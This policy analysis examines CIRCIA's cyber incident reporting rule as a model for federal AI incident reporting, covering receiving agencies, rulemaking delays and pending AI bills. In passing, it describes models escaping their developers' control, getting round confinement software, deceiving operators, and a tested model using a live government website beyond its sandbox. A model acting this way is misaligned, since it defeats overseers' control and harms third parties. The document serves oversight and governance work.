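# CIRCIA's cyber incident reporting rule as a model for federal AI incident reporting

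## What CIRCIA requires and why AI lawmakers look to it

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a United States law that requires organisations in critical sectors, such as energy, health care, banking and telecommunications, to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. No company has yet had to file a report under the act, because the requirement does not take effect until CISA finishes a regulation. CIRCIA is still an obvious reference point for Congress, where several bills would have a federal agency receive similar reports from the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence.

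### What the government could not see

In September 2023, the United States had forty-five active federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, spread over twenty-two agencies, according to P'ng (2025) in *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace*. But each served its own regulator. Nuclear plant operators reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defence contractors to the Department of Defense, and banks to their supervisors. All fifty states also had data breach laws, which mostly concern the people whose personal information has leaked. According to CISA's draft regulation, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) ("the proposed rule"), no federal law before CIRCIA supported a coordinated view of incidents across sectors, and no agency was responsible for sharing information between sectors.

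Outside those rules, reporting was voluntary, and most victims did not report. The exact share is hard to know because unreported attacks leave no record to count. The best figure comes from the FBI, which gained access to the victim list of Hive, a gang that used ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against more than 1,500 organisations in over eighty countries. Only about 20% of Hive's victims had gone to law enforcement. That figure covers a single gang, but it is based on an actual list of victims. The other figures P'ng collects are officials' estimates. In 2021 a CISA official believed that victims report about a quarter of ransomware intrusions, and the FBI has estimated that complaints capture some 12% of cybercrime. These figures measure different things, but all of them are low. Victims feared for their reputation, expected an investigation to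 take up their time, and often did not know which agency to call or what good it would do.

Two attacks drew Congress's attention to the problem. In one, in 2020, intruders planted a backdoor in an update to SolarWinds's Orion software, which up to 18,000 customers downloaded, and the government did not notice. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), the chairman, Mark Warner, pointed out that the news came from FireEye, a private security firm that had found intruders in its own network and announced it, though it had no duty to.

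In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, a large supplier of fuel to the East Coast, shut down its operations because of a ransomware attack. The company did not tell CISA, which learned of the attack from the FBI, according to CyberScoop's *Colonial Pipeline didn’t tell CISA about ransomware incident*. Four days after the attack, Breaking Defense (2021) reported, CISA still lacked the details it needed to help other companies detect the same ransomware.

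CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators that he was not surprised that details were missing so early in an investigation. A law can require a company to report by the third day, but the company can report only what its investigators have found by then.

### The two duties and what they are for

Congress passed CIRCIA the following year, and President Biden signed it in March 2022. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, puts two core duties on a "covered entity", an organisation that must report. It must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the incident has occurred. It must also report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack itself was not reportable.

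Suppose a hospital concludes at noon on Monday that intruders have locked its patient records. Its incident report is due 72 hours later, at noon on Thursday. If it pays the intruders on Tuesday evening, it must report the payment by Wednesday evening. The 72 hours start when the hospital reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so it may not wait for a confirmed finding. CISA may not demand the incident report before the 72 hours are up. Because early reports will contain gaps and mistakes, the act requires a supplemental report whenever substantial new or different information turns up, until the organisation tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

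Under the proposed rule, incidents serious enough to report are called "substantial cyber incidents". Roughly, these are incidents that badly compromise a system or its data, seriously disrupt an organisation's work, or reach the organisation through a supplier such as a cloud company.

Congress did not state the purpose of the reporting requirements in the act. Companies and trade groups asked CISA to explain it before they commented on the details. One commenter remarked that an agency trying to characterise threats would want different reports from one trying to understand weaknesses. CISA agreed that the purpose of a reporting law affects nearly everything else in it, including who reports, what they report and how fast, and worked out the purpose from the act's wording and legislative history. It found a broad aim, to protect national security, the economy, and public health and safety,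 and a set of practical aims under it. Early warning is among the most important. Another is analysing threats and trends, which lets the agency tell a campaign, in which the same attacker goes after many targets, from an isolated break-in.

An incident report can protect organisations other than the one that files it. A company describes how the intruders got in. CISA compares the description with others and sees the same method at, for example, a water utility and two hospitals. It removes the victims' names and sends out an alert with the signs to look for and the weakness to fix, so that organisations the attackers have not yet reached can fix it. For this to work, CISA needs early reports from many sectors. On the need for many sectors, CISA quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said at the SolarWinds hearing that "the more dots you have, the more likely you are to see a pattern".

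A 2021 fact sheet from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *The “Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act”*, described a bill that avoided fines to preserve CISA's voluntary partnerships with industry. CISA would ask a company that had not reported an incident for information and issue a subpoena only after other options had failed. The version that became law also relies on requests and subpoenas, which courts can enforce. Law enforcement can use the reports, but this is meant to help catch the attackers rather than punish the victims.

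### How the act becomes a working duty

CIRCIA became law in 2022, but under the U.S. Code its reporting duties start only on dates that the final rule sets. Some acts bind companies as soon as they are signed, whereas CIRCIA leaves much of the detail to CISA. It has gone through nearly all the stages between signing and the final rule.

CISA first asked for ideas in September 2022 and held listening sessions. On 4 April 2024 it published the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A proposed rule sets out the text the agency intends to adopt, the reasons for it, the alternatives and the expected costs, but it is not binding. The public then has a fixed period to send written comments, anonymously if they like, which the agency places in a public file. The agency then reviews the comments and revises its draft.

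The revised draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which reviews important regulations before agencies issue them. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 post from the law firm Wiley, notes that the text of the draft final rule is not public, though companies and trade associations can still request meetings with OMB to argue about it. They have to do so without knowing how far CISA has already met their objections. When OMB has finished its review, CISA can publish the final rule, which has the force of law.

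*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA's draft reached the White House on 1 October 2026, about a year after the deadline for the final rule, and was still pending on 10 November. Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies were then required to report incidents to CISA. An older law gives those agencies one hour from discovery to report. CISA encouraged everyone else to report voluntarily.

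The 2024 proposed rule describes requirements, narrower than CIRCIA's, under which some private companies already reported cyber incidents to CISA. Certain pipeline and rail operators reported under Transportation Security Administration directives, some electricity companies under grid reliability standards, and cloud providers under the terms on which they serve federal agencies. CIRCIA would add a reporting duty across all the critical infrastructure sectors.

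### What carries over to AI, and what does not

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Because computation is easier to measure than capability, laws typically define a frontier developer as a company that trains models using more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). State laws and a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act use the term "critical safety incident" for an AI event that a frontier developer must report. Definitions vary, but they typically include the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and a model's escape from its developer's control.

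The case for borrowing from CIRCIA rests on a problem that cybersecurity and AI share. The company at the centre of an incident learns of it first, and often nobody outside can see it, while other people remain exposed to the same danger. For example, a developer might discover during internal testing that its model can get around the software meant to confine it. Customers may be running that model behind similar software, and rival developers may have trained models that can do the same without having checked. None of them can act on what the first developer knows unless it tells somebody. It has the same reasons for silence that kept ransomware victims from calling the FBI, and it also has competitors who could benefit from the news. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official whom Mascellino quotes, says of cybersecurity that "one organization's detection is another's protection". That could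 hold for AI too, provided that the agency receiving the reports understands them well enough to turn them into warnings.

AI incidents differ from the cyber incidents CIRCIA covers mainly in where the harm comes from. CIRCIA assumes an outside attacker and treats the reporting company as the victim. That fits fairly well when someone steals an AI developer's model weights, but the developer's own product may also be the cause. A report that a model has deceived its operators or broken into another company's systems is close to an admission of fault, and people the model has harmed will want to use it as one. The developer therefore has more to lose from reporting candidly than a hospital hit by ransomware. It also has more control over the danger, because it can withdraw or retrain the model, whereas the hospital can do little about its attackers. In such a case, an agency that only collects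 and circulates warnings might seem too passive to the public, and a promise not to punish the developer would be harder to defend.

In cybersecurity, too, a company can be both the victim of an incident and its source. SolarWinds was the target of a sophisticated intrusion, and its software update then carried the backdoor to its customers. Older federal rules also place reporting duties on the makers of products. Under a Food and Drug Administration rule, one of the existing rules that CISA describes, medical device manufacturers must report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, so the rule covers near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. In that respect, lawmakers drafting an AI reporting law may have as much to learn from medical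 device rules as from critical infrastructure rules.

So CIRCIA is a model to take apart and examine piece by piece. Anyone drafting an AI counterpart has to make much the same choices as its authors and CISA, roughly in this order:

1. which agency receives the reports;
2. what Congress fixes in the statute, and what it leaves to a later rule;
3. which companies must report;
4. which events they must report, and whether near misses count;
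5. when the clock starts and how long it runs;
6. what a report contains, and what the agency does with it;
7. how to protect companies that report candidly, and how to deal with those that do not report;
8. how to spare a company from reporting one incident separately to several governments.

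## Choosing the agency that receives the reports

CIRCIA requires the companies it covers to report cyber incidents to CISA, an agency that otherwise relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. CISA warns companies about threats, scans their systems for weaknesses if they ask, and advises them after an attack. Beyond the reporting requirement, it cannot order most of them to do anything. The main AI bills now before Congress would instead put a new regulator in the Department of Commerce.

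### Why Congress chose CISA

The main argument for CISA was that it already worked with every critical infrastructure sector, unlike the regulators of single industries, and already sent out warnings. It also could not fine companies, which looked like an advantage because a company that has just suffered an attack is likely to talk more freely to an agency without that power.

In March 2022, days before CIRCIA passed, the Justice Department and the FBI publicly objected that companies would report to CISA and not to the FBI, whose agents pursue the attackers. Congress kept CISA as the receiving agency and left it to share the reports with other agencies.

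Companies worried instead that the reporting duty would turn CISA from a partner into a regulator. To run CIRCIA, CISA has to write binding rules, decide who must follow them and subpoena companies it believes have failed to report an incident. It has some experience of such work, having enforced security standards at high-risk chemical plants until Congress let that programme lapse in 2023, but most companies know it as a source of help.

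Suppose a security engineer at a water utility sees a suspicious login. Today she can call CISA and ask whether other utilities have seen the same thing. Once the final rule is in force, the utility's lawyers may want to approve the call first, because it could be used as evidence of when the utility reasonably believed an incident had occurred. If many companies do this, CISA will receive more formal reports but fewer informal ones, which can arrive earlier and contain more information. Congress left fines out of the act to limit that loss, but it is still uncertain whether this will work.

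### Regulators and non-regulators in nine industries

Other industries have faced the same choice for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

The researchers first picked industries with well-established incident reporting. They used research on those industries and on AI governance to identify seven features that distinguish reporting systems, including the system's goal, who sends and receives the reports, whether the law requires reporting, and what the recipient does afterwards. They then classified particular systems from each industry by those features. This method can show which design choices tend to go together, but it cannot measure how many accidents each design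 prevents. It also probably leaves out many failures, because it starts from industries with robust systems.

When the law compels companies to report, the recipient is usually a regulator, and the main goal is to hold companies to account. Systems that send reports to other kinds of organizations usually punish nobody and aim to learn from what went wrong. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, because the goals call for opposite designs. An agency that invites people to describe their own mistakes will learn little if it can also fine them for those mistakes.

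Aviation has the best-known example of a reporting system designed for learning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but it chose NASA, which does not regulate them, to run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA may not use them to take action against the people who sent them. Since 1975 the system has received more than two million reports, some about hazards that no other source had revealed.

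The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy this and again had NASA run the system. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought the programme ineffective. Both systems put NASA between companies and their regulator, but only the aviation system attracted the industry. Trust in the recipient seems to help, but companies also need some reason to think reporting is worth their time.

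Unlike a system that only collects lessons, a regulator can put pressure on companies. By one estimate, compulsory reports from medical device manufacturers make up 90% of the Food and Drug Administration's central database. Wei and Heim also cite research on state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, who can take them to court. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average under such laws, possibly because companies took more care once they knew they would have to report.

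But a regulator may also have reasons not to look for bad news. If it approved a product or supervised the company that made it, a serious incident reflects badly on the regulator too. An agency with no such history has less reason to avoid bad news. One example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. It has no regulatory authority and lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations, which has made them more willing to cooperate.

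CIRCIA combines the two patterns. Its reports are compulsory, as they would be under a regulator, but their purpose is learning, as at NASA. A legal requirement can get a company to file a report within three days, but it does much less to make the report informative, because the company can meet the deadline with a few careful sentences from its lawyers. CISA still depends on the company's goodwill to learn more.

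The aviation model looks even weaker for AI, and Wei and Heim doubt that it would transfer. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes jointly with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Harm from a general-purpose model can occur in almost any sector, whereas aviation incidents are confined to one. Reports would also be harder to anonymise. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment may identify its maker even with the name removed.

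Wei and Heim studied incidents in which AI causes harm and excluded outside attacks on AI systems. Their findings therefore apply more directly to cases where a model deceives its operators than to the theft of model weights, for which CIRCIA is the closer precedent.

### Who receives AI incident reports now

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, assigns receiving reports and enforcing the law to different offices. Frontier developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which plans for and responds to disasters, while the attorney general enforces the law (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025).

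New York has put a regulator in charge of incident reports. The 2025 bill for its RAISE Act would have sent them to the attorney general, according to Wei and Heim. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes, including a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a related law, SB 315.

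No federal statute specifically requires frontier developers to report incidents involving their models, but the White House has begun to demand reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces how quickly this happened. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one. Nobody processed the applications, and Anthropic told the government about them itself.

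The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Michael is the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering in the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Congress has not passed a law establishing this process, so the demand for immediate disclosure depends on the White House's influence over the companies, which is considerable but could change with the administration.

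The day after Michael's assignment, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, and NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The guidance sets up channels for developers to report control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Within about a week, there was a demand for disclosure in Washington, a defence official was designing a process to meet it, and developers had a separate, voluntary way to report to three other agencies.

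Members of Congress, by contrast, nearly agree that Commerce should receive the reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9477 on 25 June 2026, according to GovInfo's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The bill deals only with reporting and would send reports to Commerce. Moran's office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with advanced AI. Earlier in June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had released a much broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also sent incident reports to Commerce. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, noted that Moran believed a separate reporting bill might more easily attract support from both parties.

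Under Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce receives the reports and may share them with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies. No federal, state or local government may use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to respond to a danger to national security or public safety or to enforce the reporting duty itself. The Secretary can enforce that duty with subpoenas and civil penalties. The bill thus gives Commerce a regulator's power to compel reports while limiting its use of their contents to regulate developers.

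Trahan and Obernolte's next bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), comes closer to creating an ordinary regulator. They introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July version would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, this official would receive incident reports, write the rules and license the private organisations that check developers' safety measures. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that both developers and members of the public could use a confidential reporting channel.

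Trahan has since revised the bill and published a summary of the new version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision. It describes the revision as one of three serious proposals with a similar structure. Each would create a new regulator in Commerce to set up evaluations of advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones.

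The other two are the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his release on Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists incident reporting among the duties the act would impose. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the regulator would learn of some incidents without waiting for a report.

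Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill on Capitol Hill, which Politico obtained and published in October. It too relies on Commerce, but the reports that journalists have described would come from independent evaluators. These evaluators would register with the department and notify it if they found an imminent risk of one of the disasters listed in the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Their warnings about what a model might do would complement a developer's account of what a model has done, not replace it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker overall than the July FRONTIER Act.

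The table compares the federal proposals and processes with CIRCIA. For the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, it lists the regulator each would create, since that regulator would be the natural recipient of incident reports.

| Law, bill or process | Receiving agency or regulator | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | CISA | Law since 2022; duty to report awaits the final rule |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand for disclosure | Federal officials, through a process that Emil Michael is to design | White House demand, October 2026; no statute |
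| Guidance on AI control incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary, October 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House, 25 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (July version) | Introduced in the House, 23 July 2026; revised version announced in November |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Introduced in the Senate, 3 December 2026 |
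| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in Commerce | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, which would hear from independent evaluators | Leaked draft |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then will lapse, though sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Commerce, CISA or a defence agency

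One argument for choosing Commerce is its expertise. NIST, which is part of Commerce, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for evaluating AI models. If a developer reports that a model deceived its testers, CAISI's staff are better placed than most officials to judge whether the behavior is dangerous or just a quirk. Commerce could also act on the reports. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, while an agency that can only circulate warnings would have to ask the developer to stop.

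That same power is the strongest objection to Commerce, because a developer would be reporting its own failure to the department that writes its rules and can shut down its product. The July FRONTIER Act adds to this problem by letting state attorneys general receive the reports, since the ones that opt in could also sue developers for violating the act's transparency and reporting requirements. The evidence from the nine industries suggests that developers would file reports under this arrangement but would be guarded in what they disclose. The MONITOR Act would also give Commerce a reason to hide serious incidents, because each one involving a model it had approved for release would call that approval into question.

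Critics also doubt that Commerce is ready. The July bill would do little to build the office that has to carry it out, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post. By contrast, the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and moved it out of NIST into what LawAI, a legal research organisation, called a quasi-regulatory role. More money would not settle whether CAISI is independent, however. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comments on one proposed framework for governing frontier AI, objected that CAISI would develop the missing evaluation methods together with the companies it was to evaluate. The FAA's close ties with airlines helped its voluntary programmes succeed, but Wei and Heim warn that similar ties in AI could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency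 comes to serve the industry it oversees.

CISA, by contrast, has little power over developers but long experience using one company's incident to warn others. The Federation of American Scientists has argued that the federal government should act as a focal point for data on AI incidents, as it already does in cybersecurity. CISA would also be well placed to match a developer's report of an incident with the victim's. Suppose an AI agent escapes a test environment and breaks into a hospital's network. Once the final rule is in force, the hospital will have to report the intrusion to CISA if it is a covered entity. An analyst can connect the two reports within hours if the developer also reports to CISA, but if the developer reports only to Commerce, the two agencies will have to share their information first.

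CISA's main weakness is that its work assumes an outside attacker. Hoefer explains that in the October guidance, a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. CISA can tell thousands of companies which flaw to patch, but it has much less to offer when the remedy is to retrain a model or change how its developer supervises it. It would need to hire people who understand both retraining and supervision. CISA is also more than a year late with the CIRCIA rule, which weighs against having it write a second one.

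The case for a defence or intelligence agency is strongest when the threat comes from a foreign state. If spies steal a model's weights, the NSA may already know the group responsible and what else it has attacked. These agencies also have cleared staff and secure networks, which matter when a report explains in detail how a model carried out a cyberattack. The Department of War also already has an official, Michael, whose job is to design a process, while the Commerce regulator exists only in bills.

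Secrecy protects such reports but would also make them less useful to everyone else. Other developers cannot check their own models for a fault if its description is classified. Wei and Heim point out that sharing the details of a security weakness can be risky, whereas people can learn from a safety hazard only if somebody shares it. A defence agency is therefore a reasonable recipient for reports of stolen weights but a poor one for reports of most control incidents, which the developer's competitors and customers need to know about. The Department of War also buys AI models, so some of the reports would concern products it uses.

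These objections are easier to meet if other agencies can also work on the reports. The Coast Guard's National Response Center, which Wei and Heim describe, gives companies a single point of contact for oil spills, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and routes each report to the agency that deals with it. An AI version could send reports of stolen weights to CISA and the NSA, and reports of a model deceiving its operators to CAISI. Moran's bill comes close to allowing this, since Commerce could bring in other agencies to receive and analyse reports, and the limits on using a report against the developer would still apply. Those limits probably matter more to a developer's candour than which agency receives the report.

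A reporting channel may already exist by the time Congress chooses an agency. If Michael's process starts first, developers will assign staff to it, build secure links and get used to calling the Pentagon. A later law could move the reports to Commerce, but it would have to replace a working channel or leave developers reporting to both departments.

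## What to fix in the statute and what to leave to a rule

Congress wrote CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline into the act in March 2022, but in November 2026 the deadline still bound nobody. CIRCIA's reporting duty is rule-dependent, meaning it starts only after an agency has issued a regulation. Lawmakers can avoid such a wait for AI incident reports by making the duty self-executing, so that it binds companies from a date set in the statute.

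### Why there are no reports without a rule

CIRCIA postpones its reporting and data preservation duties until "the dates prescribed in the final rule". The duty to report will therefore start on the date CISA sets in the rule, which could be the day the rule is published or later.

Even if Congress deleted the act's paragraph on start dates, the definitions would still delay the reporting duty, because Congress left it to CISA to describe in the final rule which organisations are covered entities and which incidents they must report. The act lists factors CISA must consider, such as how much harm an organisation's disruption could cause and how likely attackers are to target it, but a water utility cannot tell from this list whether it has to report. Without the final rule, companies would have a 72-hour deadline and no reliable way to tell whether it applied to them.

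The act gave CISA 24 months from enactment to publish a proposed rule and another 18 months to issue the final one. It provides no fallback if CISA is late, such as a default definition or start date. A late rule also delays the monthly briefings for congressional leaders on how many reports CISA has received and what trends they show. Those briefings need not begin until 60 days after the final rule takes effect.

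The delay has little to do with CISA's ability to receive reports. CISA already accepts voluntary reports through an online portal, and on 9 November 2026 it announced a more detailed form for the portal. Mascellino points out that the announcement did not mention CIRCIA.

A rule-dependent duty also gives some companies a reason to welcome delay. They do not have to report anything until the rule takes effect, so another round of consultation does them little harm and may lead to a narrower rule. Under a self-executing duty, they would have to report in the meantime and interpret any vague wording in the statute themselves, so they would have more reason to help the agency clarify it quickly.

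Still, not every company gains from waiting. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Stalls Compliance Plans for Cyber Breach Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that hundreds of companies had been waiting since 2024 for CISA to answer their questions about the rule. One lawyer told the outlet that it was hard to urge clients to follow a rule that might not cover them.

### From enactment to White House review

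CISA kept close to the timetable at first, publishing the proposed rule in the Federal Register 24 months and 20 days after enactment. It initially gave the public 60 days to comment, until 3 June 2024, and then extended the period. In *CIRCIA* (2024), the Congressional Research Service expected a final rule in 2025 and reporting from 2026.

The administration gave up on the October 2025 deadline well before it arrived. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported that in mid-August a White House website briefly showed a regulatory agenda, the government's list of planned rules, with a new target of May 2026. The official version came out on 4 September, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*.

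In February 2026 CISA announced seven town hall meetings where companies and other outsiders could suggest how to refine the rule's scope and reduce its burden. Funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed the next day, and CISA had to cancel them. It held four in June instead.

| Date | Event | Full months since enactment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2022 | President Biden signs CIRCIA | 0 |
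| 4 April 2024 | CISA publishes the proposed rule | 24 |
| 4 September 2025 | Official agenda gives May 2026 as the new target | 41 |
| 4 October 2025 | Statutory deadline for the final rule passes | 42 |
| 13 February 2026 | CISA announces town halls for March and April | 46 |
| 14 February to 30 April 2026 | Homeland Security funding lapses | 46 to 49 |
| May 2026 | CISA reschedules the town halls; the May target passes | 50 |
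| 15 to 18 June 2026 | CISA holds the town halls | 51 |
| 3 July 2026 | New agenda gives September 2026 as the target | 51 |
| 1 October 2026 | Draft final rule goes to the White House | 54 |
| 10 November 2026 | White House review still pending | 55 |

The White House review can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), so it could last until 30 December 2026. But the White House has often cleared draft final rules within a few weeks, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

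Congress's timetable accounted for most of the wait. If CISA had met both of its deadlines exactly, the final rule would still have come 42 months after enactment. By 10 November 2026, CISA had taken 13 months longer than that.

### Why the final rule is late

CISA explained the delay in September 2025. Its director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, said many comments had asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden, clearer wording and better harmonization with other federal reporting rules. CISA would use the extra time to look for ways to meet those requests, according to CyberScoop's *CISA pushes final cyber incident reporting rule to May 2026* (2025). In a May 2026 notice, CISA added that the funding lapse had kept it from holding the town halls.

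Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, supported the delay as long as CISA used it to consider companies' feedback. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration appeared to have "burned seven months doing nothing". The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, thought the delay gave CISA a chance to bring the rule back to what Congress had intended. Garbarino and the trade group described what they hoped to gain from the delay, which is not evidence of what caused it.

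Lauren Boas Hayes, who used to run the CIRCIA programme at CISA, argued that CISA was always going to struggle to meet the deadline without a Senate-confirmed director, because the rule needed policy decisions from the agency's leadership. CyberScoop also mentions staff cuts as a long-standing worry.

The hundreds of comments, many of them critical of the rule's basic definitions, made it harder to finish, but they do not fully explain the delay. CISA had received them by the summer of 2024, and Bloomberg Government describes the February 2026 announcement as the first substantial update since then. CISA may have been revising its draft out of public view during those roughly twenty months.

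The change of administration probably explains more. President Trump took office in January 2025, eight and a half months before the deadline, and his appointees inherited the previous administration's draft, which much of industry disliked. In May 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said she would support reopening the consultation. Thompson had a political motive for blaming the administration, and Boas Hayes may have wanted to defend her old programme. But both their accounts suggest that nobody with enough authority was making the decisions in 2025.

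Congress could have foreseen this problem. A 42-month timetable fits within one presidential term only if the law passes in the term's first six months. Biden signed CIRCIA in his fourteenth month, so the deadline had to fall after the next inauguration.

The funding lapse came too late to explain the missed October deadline, but it caused delays afterwards. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), relayed a warning that the lapse would probably delay the final rule. The first town hall moved from 9 March to 15 June, a delay of 14 weeks.

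Even without the lapse, CISA would probably have missed its May target. It sent its draft to the White House 105 days after the last June meeting. The original meetings were to end on 2 April, so at the same pace it would have sent the draft on 16 July.

The time spent on harmonization is harder to estimate. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The result won't be visible until the final text is public.

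The June town halls also showed how much Congress had left open. Fein and colleagues describe how, when speakers asked for narrower definitions, CISA officials repeatedly asked them for exact wording, examples or objective criteria. More than four years after enactment, CISA was still collecting suggestions on who should report and what they should report.

Speakers also complained about the 72-hour deadline, but the act sets it, so CISA could only point out that companies may send further details later. Companies can still object to a point settled in the statute, but their objections no longer delay the rule.

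### How the AI laws and bills would start the duty

California did not have to finish a rulemaking before SB 53 took effect, because the law itself defines who must report, what they must report and how quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and frontier developers had to follow it from January 2026.

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, is closer to CIRCIA. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to designate the models and companies it covers. The Secretary would do so in rules based on model capabilities, according to *HR9477*, PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. The bill sets a reporting deadline, but the deadline applies to no developers until the Secretary acts. If Commerce is late, reporting will be delayed, as it has been under CIRCIA.

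The Secretary's task may also be harder than it looks. To measure a capability, Commerce would have to choose tests, set a threshold score and defend both choices against companies that would rather stay below the threshold.

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would settle much more in the statute itself. The bill defines a frontier developer and a critical safety incident, and gives developers 72 hours to report once they have reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred. It also lists the basic contents of a report. The Under Secretary for AI Security may require further information and set formats by regulation, but the duty to report does not depend on those regulations.

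Developers must submit their reports "through the mechanism" that the Under Secretary is to set up within 180 days of enactment. If the mechanism is not ready by then, a developer could argue that it has no lawful way to report and so cannot be in breach. The text gives this argument some support by making the 72-hour duty "subject to" the subsection on the mechanism.

This would still be a much smaller obstacle than the one CIRCIA created. The mechanism could be a secure web form, and unlike the bill's regulations, it would not obviously need a public comment period. Congress could remove the obstacle by naming a temporary place to send reports, such as the channels for AI control incidents that NIST, the NSA and CISA opened in October.

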